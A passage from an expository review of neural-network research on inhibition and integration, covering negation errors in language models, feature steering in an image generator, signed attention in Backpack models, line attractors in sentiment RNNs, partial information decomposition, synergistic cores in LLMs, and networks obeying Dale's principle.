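The models' mistakes came from later layers, which excited the wrong answer too strongly for the earlier processing of "not" to overcome. Six models ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 92 to 97 per cent of plain questions but only 45 to 58 per cent of negated ones. Adding "not" nearly always shifted the logits in the right direction, but often not far enough. Some attention heads in later layers promoted words that often occur with the negated word, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to most earlier positions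 in these layers, accuracy on negated questions rose to between 64 and 69 per cent, using the best starting layer for each model.

### Dogs that hold back cats

Concepts compete in a similar way in image generators. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns a text prompt into a picture in four steps. The model processes text and image separately and connects them through attention.

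In the graph for an image feature that represents cats, researchers found a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. They suspected that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they multiplied the activations of chosen features by negative numbers while the model generated 36 pictures from prompts about dogs. People who didn't know which change had been made then labelled the pictures.

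| Change | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Suppressor × −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features × −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | 13 of 36 |

Changing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 pictures but almost never produced a cat. Mazur and colleagues conclude that replacing one animal with another requires changing both the features for the animal present and those that suppress the alternative. They note that the strengths differed between conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution.

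Multiplying a suppressor's activation by a negative number reverses its effect, so it excites the features it normally inhibits. If the suppressor subtracts 0.5 from a cat feature, setting its activation to zero would stop the subtraction, but multiplying the activation by −30 would add 15. The cats may therefore have appeared because the suppressor excited the cat features, not just because it stopped inhibiting them. Setting its activation to zero would test this.

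The same model tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that represents red, features on the words "stop sign" had positive connections and features on "white" had negative ones, but the positive connections outweighed the negative. On eight prompts with unusual colours, the model used the requested colour in 36 per cent of pictures. This rose to 56 per cent when Mazur and colleagues inverted the red feature, and to 82 per cent when they also inverted three text features that excite it.

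A feature for "white" shows why the label "inhibitory" should apply to the connection rather than the feature. The feature counts as inhibitory in the graph for red only because red is the target, while its role in the prompt is to make something white. The same may be true of the dog suppressor, which Mazur and colleagues named for its effect in the graph for cats. Even the connection can depend on the prompt, because its strength is calculated with that prompt's attention weights held fixed.

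### A model with negative attention weights

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, tried allowing negative attention weights in a type of model called a Backpack. A Backpack gives every word several fixed vectors, called senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. In the original design the weights come from a softmax, which can't produce negative values, so context can ignore a sense but can't subtract it.

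Skianis and colleagues replaced the softmax for each sense with the difference between two:

weights = softmax₁ − λ softmax₂

Training sets λ separately for each sense. One softmax adds senses to the prediction and the other subtracts them. When the context for the word "bank" changed from a river to finance, the weight of a finance-related sense rose from +0.33 to +0.46, and the weight of a river-related sense fell from −0.10 to −0.50. In the original design, the weight of the river-related sense barely changed, from +0.07 to +0.06.

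Across the trained model, 45 per cent of the total absolute weight was negative. The negative share ranged from 26 to 61 per cent depending on the sense, so every sense was excitatory for some predictions and inhibitory for others. The sense vector itself never changes, so the context determines the sign of its weight.

A negative weight on a sense vector lowers the logits of words that have a positive dot product with it and raises the logits of words that have a negative one. For example, if the dot product is +2 for "river" and −1 for "loan", a weight of −0.5 lowers the logit of "river" by 1 and raises the logit of "loan" by 0.5.

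The signed weights lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.60 to 23.52, though an ordinary transformer with about the same number of parameters did better, at 21.09. Most of the improvement came from the subtraction, since a version that added the two softmaxes achieved only 28 per cent of the improvement. Negative weights alone were not enough, however, because another method of producing them brought no improvement.

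Using the same subtraction inside an ordinary transformer barely changed its perplexity, which was 21.00 instead of 21.09. We would expect this if ordinary heads can already subtract through **W**_OV. A Backpack gains more from negative weights because its sense vectors are fixed and nothing after the sum can reverse them.

Skianis and colleagues also removed the subtraction from a trained model by setting its negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350, far higher than in a model trained without subtraction from the start. Because the senses had developed together with the inhibition, the increase only shows how much this particular model relies on subtraction.

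Removing inhibition raised the loss by 2.45 nats after words with one meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more, and it did the most damage after tokens that are not dictionary words. If inhibition mainly served to rule out wrong meanings, the damage should have been greatest after words with many meanings. The "bank" example is real, but most of the inhibition in this model must serve some other purpose.

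## Are there units whose role is to integrate?

Calling a unit integrative can mean that it accumulates evidence over time, receives input from many sources, or carries information available only from a combination of sources. Each claim needs its own test. The evidence is clearest for accumulation, but the integrator in those cases is usually a direction across many units rather than a single unit.

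### A running total

The simplest accumulator is a recurrent unit that keeps a fraction λ of its activation at each step and adds the new input *x*, multiplied by a weight *b*:

*h*(*t* + 1) = λ*h*(*t*) + *bx*(*t*)

Without further input, the activation after *t* steps is λᵗ*h*(0). Writing the same decay as *h*(0)*e*^(−*t*/τ) gives the time constant

τ = −1/ln λ

which is the number of steps after which about 37 per cent of an input's effect remains. It is about 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and 99.5 steps for λ = 0.99. If λ is exactly 1, the unit keeps a perfect running total. If λ is above 1, the effects of old inputs grow instead of fading.

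Two units can also keep a total that neither could keep alone. Suppose both start at zero and follow the same rule:

*h*₁(*t* + 1) = 0.5*h*₁(*t*) + 0.5*h*₂(*t*) + *x*(*t*)

*h*₂(*t* + 1) = 0.5*h*₁(*t*) + 0.5*h*₂(*t*) + *x*(*t*)

| Input | Running total | *h*₁ in the intact network | *h*₁ with *h*₂ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 |

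By itself, each unit keeps only half of its activation at each step, so its time constant is about 1.4 steps. Together they preserve the total, because each replaces what the other loses. Ablating *h*₂ makes the total decay so fast that the latest input outweighs the previous two combined. But ablating *h*₁ would make *h*₂ decay just as fast, so neither unit is the integrator.

### Networks that tally good and bad words

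Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found a shared total of this kind in networks trained to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. The activity of single units seemed hard to interpret, so they studied the whole vector of activations. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in activity.

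They then searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no input. The roughly 500 points they found lay along a single curve. Such a set of states is called a line attractor, because the network's state returns to the line when pushed off it but stays wherever it is along the line. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The position along the line was therefore a tally of positive and negative words.

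Near a fixed point the network is almost linear, and its activity splits into independent directions that each fade at their own rate. In one such direction, the effect of a word *k* steps later is

λᵏ(**ℓ** · **u**)**r**

Here **u** is the immediate change that the word makes to the activations, **ℓ** determines how much of that change is added to the tally, and **r** is the direction across units that stores the tally. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one the slowest direction would still hold about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the other two about 17 per cent each.

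The vector **r** has an entry for every unit, and some units contribute more to the tally than others, but λ describes the recurrent weights as a whole. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) later worked out how training produces such a direction. For linear networks that start with small recurrent weights, they could describe learning by tracking a single λ that separates from the others.

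The linear account is only approximate. It predicted each step of the Yelp network with an error of about 10 per cent, and the errors built up over a whole review. It also left out word order.

### Adding words and combining them

Adding up a sentiment score for each word cannot handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the networks were using word order as well as the individual words. To see how, they trained networks on a toy language in which "good" counts as +1 and "not good" as −1.

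The earlier test for joint dependence distinguishes adding words from combining them. For two "good" words, it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the network adds them. "Not" has a value of 0 on its own and "not good" has a value of −1, so the test gives −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the network must be combining the two words.

The same units performed both operations, but in different directions. Words such as "good" moved the state along the line, while "not" and "extremely" pushed it off the line, where the network responded differently to the words that followed. In a network trained on real Yelp reviews, a plane captured 96.2 per cent of the variation among the states after these modifiers. Words like "not" pushed the state to one part of this plane and words like "extremely" to another. The displacement faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so a modifier affected only the next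 few words, while the tally lasted for the whole review.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed this plane from the network's state at every step. The network stopped responding to modifiers but kept tallying positive and negative words. They also added modifier effects that fade to a model that only counts words, which raised its accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, close to the best recurrent network's 95.84. These results are strong evidence that one network performed two kinds of integration without dedicated units for either.

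### How the eyes stay still

The brain has a well-studied accumulator of the same form. It turns a brief movement command into a steady signal to the eye muscles, which holds the eyes in their new position. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reports that a single neuron can usually hold its inputs for only 10 to 100 milliseconds, while circuits of this kind can integrate over 1 to 100 seconds. The eye-position circuit keeps its signal steady even in the dark, when there is no visual feedback to reveal drift.

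Two experiments suggest that this memory comes from the network. A brief current injected into a single neuron does not produce lasting activity, and drugs that weaken the synapses make activity in the whole circuit decay faster. Reconstructions of the wiring show excitatory connections between integrator neurons on the same side of the brain and mainly inhibitory ones between the two sides.

The inhibitory connections can help maintain the signal. When the left side inhibits the right, which would otherwise inhibit the left, the left side keeps itself active by disinhibition. Khona and Fiete count both this and mutual excitation as positive feedback. An integrator can therefore contain both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and "integrative" is not a third type of neuron alongside them.

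### Counting letters in a language model

A transformer has no recurrent weights, but it can still keep a running total. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up token lengths to get a character count. It represents this count as a position on a curve in its activations, using families of features that each cover part of the curve, so here too many units together represent the total.

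Other totals seem to be missing. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven open language models one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. To find out how much each position mattered, they fitted the model's final preference *y* as a weighted sum:

*y* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + error

where *x*ᵢ is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. A perfect tally gives every position the same weight *w*ᵢ.

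When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most weight, the first had slightly more than its neighbours, and most of the rest had little. The models did about as well as guessing, and often worse. When they could reason in writing first, the weights became nearly equal. When giving the final answer, the models still attended most to the first and last letters of the original sequence, but in the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, they also attended to counts they had written down.

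The accumulation may therefore happen in the written text. However, Xue and colleagues did not check whether the activations already held a running count that the models failed to use when answering directly. The models also had at most 12 billion parameters active per token, so larger ones may not have this gap. Finally, equal weights describe the behaviour of the whole system, including everything it writes, and do not locate an integrator inside it.

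### Many inputs are not enough

Integration can also mean receiving input from many sources, which is close to how neuroscientists use the word when they describe a neuron summing signals across its branches. The number of connections is a poor measure of this, because every unit in a standard layer has a weight from every unit in the layer before. A better test is to remove the sources one at a time and count how many change the unit's activation by more than a chosen threshold.

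Even this count can mislead when inputs are redundant. Suppose a unit averages 100 inputs that are always equal. Each contributes one per cent of the result, so with a low enough cutoff the count is 100, even though any one of them alone would give the same result. If the unit takes the largest input instead of the average, removing any one input changes nothing, and the count drops to zero. A feature in a cell model that receives connections from many earlier features could also be receiving the same signal from all of them.

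Averaging copies of a signal is useful if each copy is noisy. But to know whether a unit combines different information, we have to look at the information in its sources, both separately and jointly.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory has a measure for what one variable tells us about another. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

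- redundancy, which either source provides on its own
- information unique to *X*₁
- information unique to *X*₂
- synergy, which only the two sources together provide

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the difference between synergy and redundancy with two letters. A message is synergistic if one letter contains it in encrypted form and the other explains how to decrypt it, and redundant if both letters contain it unencrypted.

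The four parts have to satisfy three equations:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

*I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₁

*I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₂

XOR is the standard example of synergy. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent coin flips and *Y* their XOR. If we learn that *X*₁ is 1, *Y* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *X*₁ alone provides no information about *Y*, and neither does *X*₂. Together they determine *Y*, so they provide one bit. If no part can be negative, the last two equations imply that the redundancy and both unique parts are zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

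Most cases are less clear, because three equations can't determine four unknowns. A common solution is to set the redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*). The table uses this rule. The sources are independent coin flips except in the second row.

| Target *Y* | *X*₁ alone | *X*₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique (*X*₁, *X*₂) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
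| *X*₁, where *X*₂ is a copy of *X*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| *X*₁, where *X*₂ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The sum *X*₁ + *X*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| The pair (*X*₁, *X*₂) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The row for the sum may be surprising. By the test for joint dependence, a plain sum involves no combination at all, but here it has a full bit of synergy. Subtracting the last two equations from the first shows why:

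synergy = *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) + redundancy

For the sum, synergy is 0.5 bits plus the redundancy, so it is at least half a bit under any rule that keeps redundancy from being negative. Synergy measures what an observer could learn from the sources, and a network that shows it may be doing nothing more elaborate than adding.

The last row is the most disputed. The rule in the table gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, but the target lists two unrelated coin flips, so many people would say that the sources share nothing and that each provides one unique bit. Williams and Beer's original measure also gives a redundant bit, and Liardi and colleagues describe how the objection to this result led others to propose alternatives. There are now at least 19 approaches and no consensus. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*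 (2025) proves that three properties, each carried over from classical information theory, cannot all hold in one decomposition, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

Units can also integrate their input over time without synergy. In the two-unit accumulator, *h*₁ and *h*₂ always have the same value, so either one is enough to determine the total, and their information about it is entirely redundant.

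### A synergistic core in language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied these ideas to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of them they compared attention heads. In the DeepSeek model they compared experts, which are alternative subnetworks that the model chooses between for each token. They ranked these components in four steps:

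1. They gave the model prompts from six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to imagining the future, and had it write 100 tokens in reply to each.
2. At every token, they recorded the length of each component's output vector, which is a single number.
3. For every pair of components, they measured how much the two numbers at one moment told them about the same two numbers at the next, and estimated the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one moment to the next.
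4. They averaged these values over all the pairs containing a given component, ranked the components separately by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

Components in the middle layers came out as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

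To test whether the ranking matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated components in order from most to least synergistic and, for comparison, in five random orders. The synergistic order changed the models' predictions more. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 per cent of components and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to a random set of components, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant ones.

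They also trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the more synergistic half worked better than training a random half or the more redundant half. But the choice of heads made no significant difference with supervised training on worked solutions.

These results make the ranking useful for predicting which components matter. It is harder to say whether the ranking identifies integration, partly because a vector's length omits its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, but one promotes the words that the other suppresses. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length is a simplification. The synergy also concerns the future lengths of the outputs rather than the answer to a problem, so a highly ranked head might not be combining anything relevant to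 the mathematics.

Depth could also explain the result, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads are drawn from the whole model. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters apart from depth.

Earlier work, including the layer deletions by Lad and colleagues, found that removing middle layers did fairly little harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these tests used tasks that need little integration. This would fit the large effect on mathematics, but they did not compare equally difficult tasks that need different amounts of integration.

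### What a large ablation effect leaves open

Even with a better control, damage alone could not establish synergy. If we remove *X*₁ and keep *X*₂, the information we lose about the target is

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = unique₁ + synergy

Removing one input to XOR loses one bit, and so does removing the only source of a copied signal. A component that passes on a single crucial fact can therefore have as large an ablation effect as one that combines many facts.

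The right-hand side has no redundancy term, so disturbing redundant components should do little harm. A small effect may therefore mean that a component has a substitute, as the name movers in GPT-2 do, and a large effect may mean that it has none. Changing the component's inputs separately and together, as in the test for joint dependence, would give more direct evidence of whether it combines them.

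### Does integration mean emergence?

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) uses the synergistic core as its main example from inside language models. Researchers often say that a model, a group of AI agents or a person working with an AI is "more than the sum of its parts", but they have no shared way to check this. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Rosas also co-wrote the January study.

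The proposal makes such claims testable and distinguishes two meanings of "integrated". Parts can act as one because they all carry the same information, or they can cooperate because they carry complementary information. But addition alone can produce some synergy, as the sum of two coin flips shows, so a positive value is weak evidence that the whole exceeds its parts.

Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of terms grows so fast, which is why the January study looked only at pairs. Looking only at pairs can miss integration entirely. For example, if *Y* is 1 when an odd number of three coin flips are 1, and 0 otherwise, any two flips provide no information about *Y*, but all three provide one bit.

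The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which target and timescale they choose, and how they define redundancy. Riedl and Rosas write that the January study set redundancy to the smaller of the two mutual informations, though the study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula. They note that the simpler rule suits variables with a bell-curve distribution and otherwise gives an upper bound on redundancy. For two sources and one target, the highest possible redundancy also gives the highest possible synergy. The pattern appeared in both heads and experts, which is some reassurance about the choice of parts, but a ranking under a different measure of redundancy would be a stronger check.

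They conjecture that written reasoning helps because it breaks a problem that needs a lot of integration at once into steps that each need little. If so, a reasoning model's activations should show less synergy at each step than an ordinary model's. The written counts in the letter-counting experiment fit this idea, but Xue and colleagues did not measure synergy.

### Neurons for separate domains

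In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues reported that very different tasks rely on mostly different MLP neurons. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. If the models had a core that brings information together, we might expect these tasks to rely on the same units.

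Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored every neuron by how much its activation differed between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the answer with respect to that activation. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

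To test these scores, they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks:

| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

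Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could produce the same grouping. Han and colleagues therefore ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Direct controls for similar wording also showed that meaning did not explain all of the overlap.

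Domain selectivity describes which tasks a neuron matters for, while synergy describes how its information relates to that of other components. A neuron could matter only for arithmetic and still combine two numbers into a result that neither determines alone. Riedl and Rosas list differentiation as a requirement for synergy, because identical parts can only duplicate each other's information. The January study also measured attention heads and experts, while the August one measured MLP neurons, so heads might carry information between groups of specialized neurons.

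The August and January results would conflict if the synergistic core were a single set of units that all demanding tasks share. The August results are evidence against such a set among the most important MLP neurons, although Han and colleagues did find some neurons that served two or more domains. The January study tested accuracy only on mathematics, so it does not establish that attention heads include such a set. Ablating the most synergistic heads and running all 46 tasks would help settle the question. If accuracy fell in every domain, and fell further than after ablating other heads from the same layers, the core would appear to be shared. If different heads mattered for each domain, each specialized group would do its own integration.

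## What changes when every unit is forced to have one sign?

Most units in an ordinary network excite some targets and inhibit others. Modellers usually apply Dale's principle by requiring each unit's outgoing weights to be all positive or all negative. We can rewrite any network of ReLU units to meet this constraint without changing its output.

### Splitting a unit in two

Take a hidden unit with activation *h* and outgoing weights *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. Add a second copy with the same incoming weights and bias, so that both copies have activation *h* on every input. Then let one copy keep the positive outgoing weights and the other the negative ones. For each target *k*,

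*h* · *v*ₖ = *h* · max(0, *v*ₖ) + *h* · min(0, *v*ₖ)

One of the two terms is always zero, so the target receives the same amount as before. If we split every layer this way, both copies of a unit receive input from excitatory copies through the original positive weights and from inhibitory copies through the original negative weights. Both copies therefore have the same activation as the original unit, and the network's output stays the same.

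The network that computes both XOR and AND needs only one split. Unit *h*₂ has a weight of −2 to the XOR output and +1 to the AND output, so we split it into two copies, one for each weight. Unit *h*₁ has only a positive weight and stays as it is.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂, excitatory copy | *h*₂, inhibitory copy | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
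| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three hidden units now have a Dale index of 1. The new network still has a negative weight because a network with none is monotone and cannot compute XOR.

Splitting at most doubles the number of hidden units. It also works in a recurrent network if both copies start with the same activation, because they then receive the same input at every step. The constraint can therefore require a larger network, but it does not reduce expressive power.

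Forcing every unit to have one sign greatly reduces the number of ways to wire a fixed number of units. Haber and Schneidman (2022), in *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks*, counted the possible wiring patterns for *N* units, where each unit can excite, inhibit or ignore each of the others. There are 3^(*N*(*N* − 1)) patterns without the constraint. Under the constraint, each unit has 2^*N* − 1 options for its outgoing connections, so there are (2^*N* − 1)^*N* patterns. For 15 units, the constraint leaves about one pattern in 10³².

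### Two ways to impose the constraint

Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, wrote the recurrent weights as a product:

**W** = **W**⁺**D**

The matrix **W**⁺ has no negative entries, and its column *j* holds the outgoing weights of unit *j*. The diagonal matrix **D** has a fixed +1 for each excitatory unit and −1 for each inhibitory unit. With four excitatory units followed by one inhibitory unit, the diagonal is 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, so multiplying **W**⁺ by **D** flips the signs in the last column and leaves the other columns unchanged. Training adjusts **W**⁺ and sets any negative entry to zero, so a weight can become zero but can't change sign.

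Song and his co-authors used ReLU units, so activity could not be negative, and made 80 per cent of the units excitatory, as in the cortex. The networks learned to compare noisy signals, remember a frequency for three seconds and produce sequences of eye movements. In the signal-comparison task, the researchers aimed to match monkeys' accuracy of about 85 per cent instead of getting the best possible score, so the results don't show how much the constraint reduces performance.

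Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, took a different approach, adding separate inhibitory units between layers of excitatory ones. Li, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Learning better with Dale's Law*, write the combined weights as

**W** = **W**_EE − **W**_EI **W**_IE

where **W**_EE holds the direct excitatory weights, **W**_IE the weights onto the inhibitory units, and **W**_EI the sizes of the weights from the inhibitory units to their targets. None of the three matrices has negative entries, but **W** can. For example, if an excitatory unit has a direct weight of 0.5 to a target and also excites, with a weight of 1, an inhibitory unit that subtracts 0.8 times its activation from that target, the combined weight is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

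With this design, a single inhibitory unit is enough to reproduce any layer of mixed weights. In the XOR and AND network, we can add 2 to all four weights leaving *h*₁ and *h*₂, so that none is negative, and let one inhibitory unit subtract 2(*h*₁ + *h*₂) from both outputs:

XOR = 3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂ − 2(*h*₁ + *h*₂) = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

AND = 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ − 2(*h*₁ + *h*₂) = *h*₂

The number of units can therefore grow by much less than double, provided the inhibitory unit acts before its targets compute their activations.

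Cornford and colleagues also chose the starting weights so that inhibition would centre and standardize the excitatory activity, much as normalization layers do in ordinary networks. Suppose three units receive excitatory inputs of 6, 2 and 4. Subtracting the average of 4 leaves 2, −2 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation of about 1.63 gives 1.22, −1.22 and 0. Inhibition therefore keeps the whole layer's activity in a workable range as well as opposing particular signals.

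Cornford and colleagues' second change was to scale the updates to inhibitory units' incoming weights using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output distribution depends on a parameter. One inhibitory unit can affect every unit in the layer, so a small change to one of these weights can alter the output a lot. With both changes, the networks learned as well as ordinary ones.

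### Why the simple version learns badly

Networks with fixed signs usually learn worse than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found that this is due more to the starting weights than to the ban on weights changing sign, which can stop training from reaching a good solution.

One study compared three kinds of recurrent network: ordinary networks, networks with fixed signs as in Song's design, and a recurrent version of the design with separate inhibitory units. The tasks were adding two numbers picked out of a sequence, recognizing handwritten digits row by row, predicting words, and remembering a picture for several steps. The networks based on Song's design did worst on all four tasks, while those with separate inhibitory units did about as well as the ordinary ones.

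A recurrent network multiplies its activity by the same matrix at every step. The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks a change in activity along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If some are very large, activations and gradients can grow out of control. The starting weights of the fixed-sign networks had a few very large singular values and many small ones, while the singular values in the other two kinds of network were closer together.

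A matrix with two excitatory and two inhibitory units shows where the large values come from. If every weight has size 1, each row is (1, 1, −1, −1). When the excitatory units' activity rises by 1 and the inhibitory units' activity falls by 1, every unit's sum rises by 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The matrix's largest singular value is 4. If all four units' activity then rises by 4, each sum changes by 4 + 4 − 4 − 4 = 0.

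The matrix's eigenvalues are all zero because repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself eventually gives zero. Researchers often control the starting weights through the largest eigenvalue, which does not reflect this kind of stretching. With random weights of mixed sign, the columns average about zero, so the problem largely disappears. Li and colleagues offer this only as an intuitive explanation, since singular values don't simply add up when two matrices are added.

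To separate the effect of the singular values from that of the constraint, they swapped the singular values of an ordinary network and a fixed-sign one before training. They also froze the signs in ordinary networks and let them change in fixed-sign ones. The table shows the change in test error on handwritten digits, in percentage points. The two kinds of network originally differed by 2.3 points.

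| Change | Ordinary network | Fixed-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the sign constraint on or off | 0.7 worse | 1 better |
| Exchange the starting singular values | 1.5 worse | 2 better |

The ordinary networks give the clearer comparison because results for the fixed-sign networks varied by about a point either way. In the ordinary networks, the singular values hurt performance about twice as much as the constraint did.

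Li and colleagues also found a way to predict how well a fixed-sign network would learn. If σ̄ᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, the measure is

*H* = −(1/log *N*) Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ

Four equal singular values give *H* = 1, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 0.68. Networks with a higher *H* before training tended to make fewer errors afterwards. Having few inhibitory units lowered *H*, and having more units overall raised it, so a small network with balanced numbers of excitatory and inhibitory units could outperform a larger one dominated by excitatory units. Networks with separate inhibitory units learned well even when they had only one such unit.

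### Close imitation and tolerance of noise

Haber and Schneidman tested whether one-signed networks can imitate ordinary ones of the same size. They simulated networks of ten neurons that either fire or stay silent in each 20-millisecond step, and compared how often each pattern of firing occurred. For each of 2,000 random mixed-sign networks, they trained a one-signed network to reproduce its response to a stimulus. Half of the neurons in each one-signed network, chosen at random, were excitatory, and the rest were inhibitory.

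An observer would need about 2,000 time steps to tell the imitation from the original. When the networks had to match responses to 30 stimuli, an observer would need only about 200, or four seconds of activity. The remaining difference was about as large as the effect of 25 per cent random noise in the original's synapses. The constraint did make the imitation less accurate, since an unconstrained network trained on a single stimulus came about seventeen times closer by the same measure. But Haber and Schneidman point out that the imitations are already about as close as the noise in real synapses would allow.

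In a second model, with 100 units and continuous firing rates, the steady responses of the originals and the imitations correlated at about 99 per cent. This model is a weaker test of Dale's principle because it has no ReLU and its rates can become negative.

Random changes to the synapses also affected one-signed networks less, on average, than networks of mixed sign for 98 per cent of stimuli. For 84 per cent of stimuli, however, one-signed networks were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' firing thresholds. This sensitivity could make it easier for them to learn by adjusting whole neurons.

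Haber and Schneidman tested this by training only three numbers per neuron: its threshold, one factor for all its incoming weights and one for all its outgoing weights. A ten-neuron network then has 30 numbers to learn instead of 90 separate weights. They trained the networks to match the firing of ten neurons recorded from a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Training individual weights was more accurate, but when only the three numbers per neuron were trained, one-signed networks did better than mixed ones.

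These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. Haber and Schneidman's networks were small, had equal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and only had to imitate another network's activity. Li and colleagues trained networks to solve tasks over many steps, where poor initial weights can impair learning more.

### Pairs of excitatory channels

*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* extends the constraint to the training signals. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, sends error signals that can be positive or negative back through the network. A biological neuron can't send a negative signal, so a network can satisfy Dale's principle while it runs and still violate the same biological limits while it learns.

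The 2026 design replaces each hidden unit with a small circuit that has an "on" channel and an "off" channel. If the circuit's two inputs are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the channels are

on = max(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − θ, 0)

off = max(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − θ, 0)

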